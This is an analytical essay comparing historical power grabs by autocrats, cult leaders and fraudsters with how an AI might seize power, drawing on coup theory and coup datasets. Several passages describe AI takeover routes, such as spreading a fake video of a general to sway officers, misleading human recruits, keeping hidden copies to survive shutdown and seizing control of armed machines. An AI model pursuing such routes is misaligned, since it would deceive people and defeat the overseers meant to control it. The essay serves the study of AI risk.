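# How individuals have seized power, and which obstacles an AI would face

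## The question, the comparison class and five sources of power

A single person can physically overpower one or two others at best, has to sleep, and can be killed by almost anyone with a weapon. Yet individuals have ruled states of many millions, directed the daily lives of whole communities and controlled billions of dollars that belonged to other people. Political thinkers have long asked how they managed it. More recently, researchers who ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) could seize power have turned to human cases for evidence on how an attempt might go and what might stop it.

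In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume reasoned that the governed could always overpower their governors, so a government must depend on people's beliefs, chiefly that it benefits them and has a right to rule. He applied this to tyrants too. A Roman emperor might force unarmed subjects to obey against their will, but he had to lead his own guards through their beliefs. Fear alone was not enough, since a tyrant's own "bodily force can reach but a small way" and people fear him only because they expect others to carry out his orders.

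Nearly two centuries earlier, the French jurist Étienne de la Boétie described the chain of people who carry out a ruler's orders in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*. Five or six men have the ruler's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand who run provinces and finances. The chain continues down until it ties millions of people to the ruler. La Boétie thought guards and weapons were largely for show, since more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

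Hume explained obedience mainly by belief and de la Boétie mainly by profit, and the question is still not settled. *When to expect a coup d'état?*, a statistical study of what precedes coups, opens with a remark by the political scientist Adam Przeworski: "I have often wondered why people with guns ever obey people without them." He added that he did not think anyone knew yet.

### Power grabs and three groups of people who made them

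A power grab is an attempt by one person, or one agent, to gain control that the existing rules do not grant. An elected leader makes a power grab by cancelling the next election, but not by winning the first one. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He distinguished it from authority, which exists only where people obey a command because it is a command. A big bank that forces smaller banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if it can expect them to obey its orders whatever the orders contain. An AI could conceivably hold a good deal of the bank's kind of power without having any authority.

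Three groups of people have made power grabs often enough to compare. The first is autocrats, who gained control of a state, including its army, courts and taxes. Some took power in a coup, an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting leader. Others already led the state and carried out a self-coup, an unlawful or rule-bending move to extend or enlarge their own power. Scholars have counted coups and self-coups across many countries and decades, so most of the statistics are about autocrats.

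Cult leaders controlled far fewer people, but much more deeply. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the American preacher Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, most of them after taking poison at his urging. Jones had no state behind him, so cases like his are evidence of how far personal influence can go without one.

Corporate fraudsters gained control through false records. Bernard Madoff's firm sent clients statements of trades it never made, and the clients left their money with the firm. They took no orders from him and did not know they had anything to resist. Of the three groups, fraudsters depended least on physical presence, so they are an obvious place to look for parallels with software.

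### The five sources

Loyal followers are people who reliably carry out a leader's wishes, even when doing so is against their own interests. De la Boétie's six are the simplest example. Weber thought that ruling a large number of people normally takes a staff of such followers, and that a staff held together only by pay and advantage is relatively unstable.

Weber argued that rule is steadied by legitimacy, the belief among people who obey that the one giving orders has a right to give them. He distinguished three grounds for that belief, which rulers combine in practice. On legal grounds, people obey an office and the rules that created it, as a taxpayer obeys an inspector he has never met. On traditional grounds, they obey the person who occupies a position that custom has made sacred, such as a hereditary king. On charismatic grounds, they obey a particular individual out of devotion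 to his holiness, heroism or exemplary character.

Weber also described an extreme case, in which a ruler's bodyguards share his interests and his subjects are helpless. Such a ruler can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards his subjects, but he still needs some basis for his authority over the bodyguards. Hume made the same point about the emperor's guards. A machine army would change this dependence on human guards.

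Charisma is one of Weber's grounds of legitimacy, but it works differently enough from law and custom to count as a separate source of power. It rests on followers' belief that a leader has exceptional personal qualities, whether or not the leader has them, and it requires no office. Weber's examples include Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, although Weber allowed that Smith might have been a sophisticated swindler. Charisma also needs proof, so a leader who fails for long, and above all one who stops benefiting followers, is likely to lose it. Chinese emperors had to do public penance after droughts and floods, and a run of such disasters could force an emperor to abdicate.

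Violence means force or the threat of it. On 11 September 1973, the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI, but notes that humans carried out every part of it. An individual who uses violence nearly always relies on other people to carry it out, and so needs loyal followers unless the weapons can operate without soldiers.

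Institutional capture is gaining control of an existing organisation, such as an army, ministry, court or board, so that its ordinary routines serve the captor. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that building a new base of power is slow and conspicuous, whereas an existing office already has a legitimacy that others coordinate around. It contrasts the American occupation of Japan, which governed through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy and succeeded, with the 2003 occupation of Iraq, where the occupiers dismantled the state and chaos followed.

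The Japanese case also shows how much the sources overlap. Someone who captures a ministry also gets its staff, its legal standing and sometimes its police.

### Reproduce, bypass or never obtain

An AI seeking a human ruler's position might reproduce each source of power, bypass it or never obtain it. Reproducing a source means getting what the ruler had, such as people who knowingly follow the AI or a public that accepts its orders as rightful. Bypassing a source means doing without it. If the AI's factories run without workers, for example, it doesn't need workers' loyalty. The third case is a source the AI needs but cannot get.

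An AI's inability to reproduce a source of power is therefore an obstacle only if the AI also can't do without that source. If nobody would ever die for an AI, for example, that protects people only as long as an AI needs someone to. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argued that AI could bypass the need for people in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems. Today, she said, anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs large numbers of willing people, and their willingness limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. Whether it does will depend on how much of those people's work AI can automate and very little on charm or persuasion, so different sources of power call for quite different evidence.

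"Never" is the hardest verdict to support, because evidence about present systems and law can show that no route is open now but can only sometimes give a reason why none will open later.

### An AI acting for itself, and a person with an obedient AI

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses the term AI takeover only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He sets aside AI-enabled coups, in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) compares the two. Both begin when humanity develops superhuman AI. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it.

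*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents a dilemma: making AI obey its controllers would reduce the danger of AI takeover but would also give those controllers an unparalleled concentration of power. A president or chief executive with an obedient AI starts with advantages that an AI acting for its own ends lacks: an office, a legal identity, a bank account and public recognition. The AI would have to acquire these, do without them, or work through someone who has them. Working through someone else makes the two cases harder to distinguish, since a president manipulated by an AI might look much like a president consolidating power in a crisis.

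The strongest AI models at the end of 2026 work as agents that take a goal, plan towards it, write and run software, and operate alone or in large teams. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Developers' methods for aligning and monitoring them are still imperfect.

Whether an AI would try to seize power at all is a separate dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the desire for domination to natural selection, which made humans compete for resources and status. It argues that developers select AI for usefulness, which produces systems more inclined to flatter people than to seize power. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that money, resources and open options help with almost any objective, so a system that manages a supply chain could accumulate them without wanting power in any human sense.

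The evolutionary argument rules out one motive, rivalry for the top position, but not the motive of seeking power as a means to other goals. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI systems will pursue distant goals persistently enough for accumulating power to be worthwhile. Bales takes this possibility seriously, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. In either case, the motives of past usurpers are a poor guide to how often an AI would try to seize power, but their methods and the obstacles they met are more useful.

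### How the comparison can mislead

A comparison class, which forecasters also call a reference class, is a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is and how it might go. For example, an insurer might price a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers in the same city. This method is hard to apply to power grabs because the famous cases are known for having succeeded.

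In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed how this can affect an inference. Scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments all kept organised labour weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the wider set, which included many stagnant countries that had repressed labour just as hard, the figure fell to 7% and the slope was slightly negative.

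A list of Caesar, Napoleon and Lenin can lead to the same mistake. All three were bold, but so were many plotters who were quickly killed, and nobody can tell how much boldness helped without counting them too. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, drew on three successful conquerors, and he conceded that such a set of cases proves nothing about AI. Records of fraud have the opposite bias. They mostly contain frauds that somebody exposed, so they overstate how often fraudsters fail, by an unknown amount.

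The cases also influence one another. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* (2021) describes the effects of the Free Officers' coup in Egypt in 1952, which probably inspired coups in Iraq in 1958, Yemen in 1962 and Libya in 1969. Middle Eastern monarchies learned from it too, and took measures to protect themselves against their own officers.

Statistical studies disagree about how general this is. Some found that a coup makes others nearby more likely, while one found the reverse in Latin America. *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) found no contagion worldwide and argued that earlier methods could not distinguish imitation from clustering or from shocks that hit several countries at once. Good Authority replies that the usual tests look only about three years ahead and would therefore miss everything that followed from Egypt. Whether officers copied each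 other or reacted to the same conditions, their coups were not independent, so fifty coups provide less evidence than fifty independent trials would.

The choice of reference class can settle the answer in advance. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* uses the phrase "reference-class tennis" when it attacks the comforting claim that stable democracies do not have coups. Chile was a stable democracy until 1973, Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and it is debatable whether the Weimar Republic belongs in the class. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried many classes and ways of combining them, and got probabilities from 5% to 60% that artificial general intelligence would come to control the resources humans now control. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and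 argues that no reference class exists for existential risk from AI. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

Freitas Groff's range is so wide that it is close to no estimate, and the human record cannot give us a probability of AI takeover. The record can still show at which steps people failed and why, and we can then ask whether the same reasons would apply to an AI. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* similarly defends historical rates as a way to show what has changed.

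At least three things are different for an AI. One is that people can copy it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that human cognitive powers, unlike an AI's, are bound to individual brains, so an AI might staff an organisation with copies of itself instead of recruiting. But copies need computing power, and Hadshar concedes that a shortage would slow the process.

An AI also has no body, so nobody can imprison or shoot it, and it does not grow old. But it needs people or robots to do anything physical, such as standing in front of a crowd or holding a rifle.

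An AI runs on hardware that others own. A dictator's enemies have to get past his guards, but the owners of a data centre can cut the power to an AI unless it has already copied itself elsewhere or given them a reason to leave it running.

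## Models of why rulers need other people

Political scientists have formally modeled the dependence of rulers on other people, which Hume and de la Boétie described, by working out what a self-interested ally, supporter or officer would do. These models are useful for studying AI because one can replace the people with machines that do not bargain, fear or defect, and see which quantities change. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI systems would be that obedient, even to copies of themselves.

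### Bargains that nobody enforces

When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he was a trained eye doctor who had entered politics only after a car accident killed his elder brother, the intended heir. He could not have governed alone. Towards the end of his life, Bashar's father had assembled a group of old comrades-in-arms, business elites and ruling Baath Party officials to back his son. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik calls such a group a ruling coalition, meaning the people who support a dictator and who, together with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. Dictators have to fear the population too, but Svolik thinks regime insiders are usually the greater danger. Insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who fell unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008.

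In his model, the dictator agrees to share power with his allies, for instance by giving them ministries or army commands. A court could enforce such a bargain in a democracy, but no outside authority can do so at the top of a dictatorship, and either side may resort to violence. The allies can hold the dictator to his word only by threatening to overthrow him, and the threat deters him only if he believes they would carry it out.

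That is hard to believe when the breach is small. Suppose the allies hold half of the regime's power, and that their share is also their chance of winning a rebellion. The dictator replaces a general on their side with a friend, which lowers their share to 48%. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to regain two percentage points, so the allies do nothing. The next grab is just as small, but a rebellion would now have only a 48% chance of success. After fifteen such grabs, the allies' share is down to 20%, and the dictator has much less to fear from them.

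Allies who realized that a dictator was amassing power at their expense would rebel early, while they still had an even chance of winning. But secrecy surrounds the top of most dictatorships, so allies often cannot tell a grab for power from an ordinary dismissal. Svolik concludes that a dictator can rise from first among equals to invincible autocrat, but that few will. He calls the regime a contested autocracy while allies can still threaten a rebellion, and an established autocracy once they no longer can. Stalin moved from the first to the second with the purges. When established autocrats lose power, their allies are usually not the cause. A foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke.

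Committees and rules can slow a dictator down, because regular meetings let his allies see what he is doing. But Svolik argues that such institutions restrain a ruler only while his allies could still remove him. China's collective leadership constrained Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, whose coalitions were evenly balanced, but not Mao Zedong, whose personal following far exceeded anyone else's.

A dictator also can't rely on soldiers instead of allies. Soldiers strong enough to crush the opposition are also strong enough to turn on the ruler, which is why President Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his army small and underequipped. Soldiers can also stop obeying, as in Romania in December 1989, when the army refused to keep using force against protesters and Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days.

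If machines did the work of generals and officials and could not rebel, the allies' chance of winning a rebellion would fall towards zero, and a ruler could become an established autocrat without the long series of small grabs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion about dictators with obedient AI. But if the AI running a dictator's army has aims of its own, it can turn on him as his generals could have.

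### The price of a supporter

Svolik's model concerns what a dictator's allies could do to him, while selectorate theory concerns what he has to give them. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition its central committee. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is roughly a majority of voters.

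Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give an example of why the size of the winning coalition (W) matters. A leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. With a winning coalition of 10, she can give each member $100, which they prefer. With a coalition of 100, she can give each member only $10, so they would rather have the public good. Leaders who depend on many people therefore have a selfish reason to govern well.

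For a given W, a larger S reduces what a supporter can expect to receive after changing sides. If a ruler with W = 10 and S = 1,000 shares out 1,000 units, each member of his coalition gets 100. A rival who would control the same 1,000 units can also promise 100, but nobody knows whom he will keep once he is in power. He needs only 10 of the 1,000 people, so a supporter who defects has a W/S chance, or 1%, of a place in his coalition, and can expect 1 unit on average.

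The ruler therefore doesn't need to pay anyone 100. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), lecture slides from the University of Chicago, works through a one-round version of the model. If public goods are too expensive to be worth offering, the ruler has to spend just over R × W/S, where R is his total budget. In this example, that is about 10 units, or slightly more than 1 for each supporter, and he keeps the other 990.

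The original model has many rounds, and a rival can pay defectors handsomely in the round in which he takes power, though they cannot count on a place in his coalition afterwards. The rival's offer makes loyalty more expensive. Suppose that supporters care only about their own payments and value each year's payment at nine-tenths of the previous year's. An income of 10 a year is then worth about 100 today, as much as the rival's largest one-off payment, so the ruler has to pay each supporter roughly 10. He spends roughly 100 in all and keeps about 900.

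Many dictators fall to their own insiders, which is odd if loyalty is this cheap. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) gives part of the explanation: the theory assumes a challenger who obeys the existing rules of the polity, and a general with tanks does not. *Coups* (2025) extends the theory to coups and finds them likely when the winning coalition is small or middling, close to the size at which its members benefit least from belonging. Paying supporters the bare minimum can stop them from following a lawful rival, but it gives them little reason to protect the ruler from an armed one.

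The same logic makes it harder for an AI to recruit people. A potential recruit can ask whether the AI will still need him after it has won. If machines will do most of the work by then, his chance of a place in the later coalition may be far below 1%, and a promise of future reward is worth almost nothing to him. The AI would have to reward him in advance or mislead him about how much it will need him.

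Machines would reduce W for a ruler already in power, because every official or soldier they make dispensable drops out of the winning coalition. If W falls from 10 to 2, the amount the ruler pays the coalition in the one-round version falls from about 10 units to about 2. The ruler also loses his selfish reason to provide public goods. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have similarly depended on their whole populations for labour, taxes and military service, which has kept even autocracies partly tied to what people want. W would stay above zero as long as people could still switch off the machines or refuse to repair them.

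### An officer decides whether to join a coup

Selectorate theory treats supporters as people who compare offers from rival leaders. During a coup, an officer's more urgent problem is guessing what the other officers will do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh based his account of coups in *Seizing Power* on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Singh argued against two older ideas. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, treated them as battles, which the more competent side is likely to win. Others treat them as elections among officers, which the more popular side wins.

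Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. In an invented example, an officer who joins a coup gets +2 if it wins, perhaps a promotion, and −8 if it fails, perhaps a firing squad. If he stays loyal, he gets −3 if the coup wins, because the new rulers will dismiss him, and 0 if it fails. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup will win.

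- Joining is worth 2p − 8(1 − p), which equals 10p − 8.
- Staying loyal is worth −3p.
- He joins if 10p − 8 is greater than −3p, which means that p must be greater than 8/13, or about 62%.

Suppose the officer first thinks the coup has an even chance of succeeding. Joining is then worth −3 and loyalty −1.5, so he stays loyal. Then a general comes on the radio, announces that the army has taken power, and names the units that have joined him. The officer now puts the chance at 70%. Joining is now worth −1 and loyalty −2.1, so he joins, even though his opinion of the government hasn't changed and he expects to be worse off than before the coup either way.

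The broadcast works because each officer knows the others are listening. If they all put the coup's chance of success at 50%, they stay loyal and it fails. If they all put it at 70%, they join and it succeeds, even if the general was lying about the units. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh said that this is why plotters announce victory so early. He doubted that social media could easily replace a broadcast, because people receive information privately on a service like Twitter and cannot be sure what everyone else has seen.

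Singh's main example outside Ghana is the Soviet coup of August 1991. The officials and generals who tried to take power had the support of the top military command and far more force than their opponents. Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost.

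The statistics support the same conclusion, but less clearly. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup* gives Singh's success rates by the rank of the plotters: almost 70% for coups from the top of the army, just over 40% for coups from the middle and under 30% for coups from the bottom. Singh attributes the difference to generals being better able to make a coup look like a settled matter. But generals can also give orders to more troops, so someone who thinks of coups as battles would expect a similar pattern.

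*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives the idea a fuller mathematical form. In its model, a coup succeeds if the share of people who take part is at least θ, a measure of the regime's strength. If θ is zero or less, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone does. In between, the outcome depends on how many people join. Each person receives a slightly inaccurate signal of θ and joins if that signal is below some cutoff. Those who join gain b if the coup succeeds and lose k if it fails, while those who stay out get nothing either way.

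With b = 2 and k = 8, a person in this model joins only if he thinks success is more than 80% likely. The officer's threshold was 62% because he also expected the winners to punish him for staying loyal. So fear of being on the losing side can bring people into a coup they would otherwise have avoided. Real people may not calculate this neatly, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such models have only limited support from laboratory experiments.

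### Orbach's objections

The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, finds the coordination theory useful but rejects some of the conclusions Singh draws from it, above all that ideology does not matter in a coup and that civilians hardly matter. He also thinks the evidence is too narrow. The sample leaves out every coup before 1950, and seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth are from Ghana.

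In February 1936, a group of junior Japanese officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of central Tokyo. The army's leadership was divided, and some undecided officers seem to have considered joining. The emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and told his generals that if they did nothing, he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself. Even the rebels considered his authority divine. Once his wishes were clear, nobody with influence could keep supporting them, and the coup collapsed within days.

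The German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 did much of what Singh would advise. They told commanders that the whole army had joined them, and for a few hours, while nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive, many officers took this seriously. But the conspirators had failed to capture the radio stations. When the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, broadcast that Hitler had survived, even some of their supporters deserted. The conspirators kept claiming that everyone was with them, but this no longer sounded credible. Orbach points out that both sides had assumed from the start that ordinary soldiers would not follow the generals against a living Hitler.

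Both cases are largely consistent with the idea that officers try to guess what other officers will do, but they count against the claim that ideology is irrelevant to the guess. An officer who detests the government might value a successful coup at +5 instead of +2, which would lower his threshold modestly, from 62% to 50%. Ideology had a larger effect on expectations in Tokyo and Berlin, where every officer knew that the others, or their soldiers, revered the emperor or Hitler, and could predict what they would do. Legitimacy can therefore protect a ruler even from officers who do not believe in it, as long as they think everyone else does.

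The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for Singh's theory to explain. The plotters seized the state television station and broadcast a statement, which Kilford (2018), in *The Night That Shook a Nation*, quotes as "the wish and order of the Turkish Armed Forces". President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to capture or kill, replied by video call on CNN Türk. Crowds surrounded the tanks, all the major opposition parties condemned the coup, and it failed. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country cannot decide the outcome with one broadcast, because they cannot silence everyone else, and that street protest can matter after all.

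Singh blamed the coup's failure on how the plotters carried it out. They did not shut down CNN Türk in time, and they had a newscaster read an anonymous statement. A general who shows his face stakes his life on the coup, so officers can infer that he expects to win. Singh's explanation is plausible, but so are simpler ones. The Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis that blames the failure partly on incompetence, since the plotters did not even arrest the president or the prime minister. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned that too little was known about the coup to explain reliably how the plotters had planned it.

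The theory may also explain too much. If every failed coup is judged afterwards to have had a poor broadcast, no case could count against the theory. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raised a related doubt in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the broadcasts and caused enough confusion to deter senior officers from resisting, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them anyway. Singh treats the near-success as evidence for his theory, while Rabinowitz thinks it shows that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

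Singh's account suggests that an AI facing human officers would not need to be liked, or even to have real supporters, if it could control what the officers believed about one another. A convincing fake video of a general might have the same effect as the general himself for an hour, though the real general could go on air and deny it.

Machine soldiers would reduce the share of armed force whose behaviour depends on what its members expect the others to do. Machines that obey whoever holds the right credentials have no 62% threshold, and a broadcast would not change which side they take. A coup would then look more like one of Luttwak's battles, fought mainly for control of the machines, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that there would be little need for conspirators. But machines that nobody can bluff would also be an excellent defence for a lawful government that kept control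 of them.

### Arms, command and proximity

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that every member of the selectorate carries equal weight. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, instead assumes that a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, so the commander of a tank unit near the palace may decide the outcome. In his model, adding supporters who have none of these makes no difference, even if there are ten thousand of them.

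Capozza also argues that plotters strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. The success rate of coups, close to one-half, therefore reflects how plotters weigh the rewards against the risks and reveals little about the strength of the governments they attack. Plotters with less to lose would strike at worse odds. An AI with hidden copies of itself elsewhere might be in that position if it cared only that some copy survived.

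Because the winners purge the losers, undecided officers in the model hurry to join the likely winner instead of waiting for others to take the risk. A reputation for savagery therefore helps the plotters, up to a point. In the earlier example, suppose the plotters are known to shoot officers who stay loyal, so that an officer loyal to a government that falls ends up with −8 instead of −3. The threshold for joining drops from 62% to 44%. But purges also damage the state the plotters want to take. If they ruin it so badly that even an officer on the winning side ends up with −5 instead of +2, the threshold rises to about 73%. At the extreme, Capozza argues, coups stop altogether because the state is no longer worth having.

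The claim that numbers add nothing looks too strong for coups and uprisings among humans. By Orbach's account, crowds without tanks played a large part in defeating people who had them in Turkey. In Romania, the army stopped shooting at protesters who had no command over it. Numbers could matter in both countries because armed men had to decide whether to fire into a crowd.

Machines would not hesitate in that way, so Capozza's assumption would fit them better than it fits people. They would not fear a purge either, so plotters could not sway them with a reputation for savagery. In the model, the weight now spread among thousands of armed soldiers, each with some ability to refuse orders, would go entirely to whoever commanded the machines. This also limits what an AI could gain by copying itself. A million copies with no weapons, no place in a chain of command and no access to the systems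 that matter would have no more weight in this model than a mob. To gain any, they would have to take control of armed machines or influence the people who command armed soldiers.

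## What counts of coups and self-coups show

If arms, command and proximity decide coups, people near the top of a state should succeed more often than people further down. Political scientists have compiled lists of hundreds of coups that can be used to test this. About half of the coups on most lists succeeded, but this doesn't mean that anyone who tries to seize power has even odds.

### What belongs on the list

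On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niger's capital, Niamey, fought for several hours against forces loyal to the military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) cites state media, which blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" and said that loyal forces had retaken the airbase. The same day, the political scientists Powell and Thyne tentatively added the event as a coup attempt to their list of coups since 1950, a standard resource in the field. Three days after the fighting, Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) reported that the soldiers had clearly attacked several strategic sites, but that the public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to take power. If there was no such plan, the event was a mutiny and does not belong on a list of coups.

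Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require ten days, accept only coups led by military officers and leave out events whose plotters they could not identify. They started mainly from Powell and Thyne's list, checked it against newspaper archives, dropped 34 events and added 37 others. The two lists therefore differ on dozens of cases, but their totals for 1950 to 2017 are similar. Albrecht and colleagues count 229 successes in 477 coups, and Powell and Thyne count 235 in 475.

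Counting plots that never reached an attempt makes a larger difference. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

- Without the conspiracies, the success rate is 472 out of 880, or about 54%.
- With them, it is 472 out of 1,161, or about 41%.

The first figure covers plotters who acted, and the second covers all plots known to scholars. The true rate for all plots is probably even lower, because plotters who quietly gave up left no record. But governments may have invented some of the recorded conspiracies as an excuse to arrest rivals, and excluding those would raise the rate.

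In *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, Zhu (2024) used a more recent version of Powell and Thyne's data and found that 245 of 491 coup attempts (49.9%) succeeded. The success rate ranges from 40% to 51% across the six datasets that Albrecht and colleagues compare.

### Who wins

Singh found that coups succeed more often the higher the plotters' rank, which fits the prediction that insiders do better. Albrecht and colleagues looked at political position instead of rank. They call a coup an elite officer coup if its leaders already belonged to the political elite, for instance as defence ministers, army chiefs or members of a ruling junta. They call all others combat officer coups, led by soldiers for whom the army is a job. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%.

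The two classifications often put the same coup in different categories. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952 as a political outsider, although a general took part. In 1954 he was still a colonel but sat on the ruling junta, so Albrecht and colleagues class his coup against the same general as an elite coup. At least 49 of their combat officer coups included a general, and at least 40 of their elite coups did not. The gap in success rates is just as wide when scholars sort plotters by political position as when they sort them by rank, so a seat in the ruling group seems to help a plotter whatever his rank.

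Firepower does not explain well which coups succeed. The majors and colonels in the middle of Singh's scheme directly command the fighting units, yet they succeed less often than generals. Capozza likewise observes that the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rates.

Insiders also bring down most of the dictators who are removed unconstitutionally. Svolik counted 205 of 303, or about two-thirds. The share is lower when all exits from office are counted, including lawful ones and natural deaths. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) cites an estimate that coups account for nearly one-third of all exits by autocratic leaders.

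Popular support seems to help plotters as well. Baker and colleagues used Cline Center data for 1950 to 2021 and found at least one coup event in 839 of 10,764 country-years (one country in one year). Of the 82 popular coups, 71 succeeded, while none of the 198 conspiracies did. The result for conspiracies is probably an artefact of the labels, since the Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from realised coups and would not count a successful plot as a conspiracy. The result for popular coups is harder to dismiss, and it counts against Capozza's claim that having more people adds nothing. However, crowds may have joined some of these coups because the plotters were already winning.

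Handbooks for plotters advise them to capture the leader. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, tested this advice with new data on what happened to leaders during coups between 1950 and 2017. Coups were significantly more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader, and plotters were less likely to capture leaders who had created a presidential guard. This fits the idea that physical proximity to the leader matters, but it does not prove that capture itself decides the outcome, because strong plotters may be better at both capturing leaders and winning coups.

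### The coups of 2025 and 2026

UNDP's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026), a policy paper from the United Nations Development Programme, describes three recent cases in Africa.

In Madagascar, young people began nationwide protests in September 2025 after repeated water and electricity outages. On 11 October, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel and administration, sided with the protesters, and President Andry Rajoelina left the country. The High Constitutional Court declared a power vacuum, and within a week Colonel Michael Randrianirina took office as interim president. The court's declaration let the new rulers argue that their takeover was legal.

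Senior army officers in Guinea-Bissau, reportedly including the army chief of staff, detained President Umaro Sissoco Embaló at his palace on 26 November, the day before official election results were due. He later left the country, and a transitional government took over.

On 7 December, a group of soldiers in Benin attacked President Patrice Talon's residence and briefly held the state broadcaster. They announced on television that they had removed him and dissolved state institutions. The coup failed, as Turkey's had in 2016 despite a similar broadcast.

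Junior officers and frontline soldiers allegedly took part in the 2026 coup attempt in Niger. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou argues that soldiers like these bear the burden of a war against jihadists but have little say in how the junta fights it. Russia said troops from its Africa Corps had helped defend the government, according to allAfrica's *Niger Junta Remains in Control After Attempted Coup* (2026).

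The chief of staff's success and the junior officers' failure fit the statistics on rank. Madagascar fits them less well because a colonel from an administrative unit won there, though large crowds supported him and the president fled.

### Leaders who extend their own rule

A leader who already holds office does not have to capture anyone. Zhu defines autocoups as attempts by sitting leaders to stay beyond their original term by extra-constitutional means. His dataset contains 83 between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 (77%) succeeded.

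| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Becoming leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 |
| One-time extension | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 |
| Moving power to a new office and taking it | 4 | 2 |
| Refusing to accept election results | 3 | 0 |
| Ruling through a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
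| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 |
| Rigging elections | 1 | 0 |

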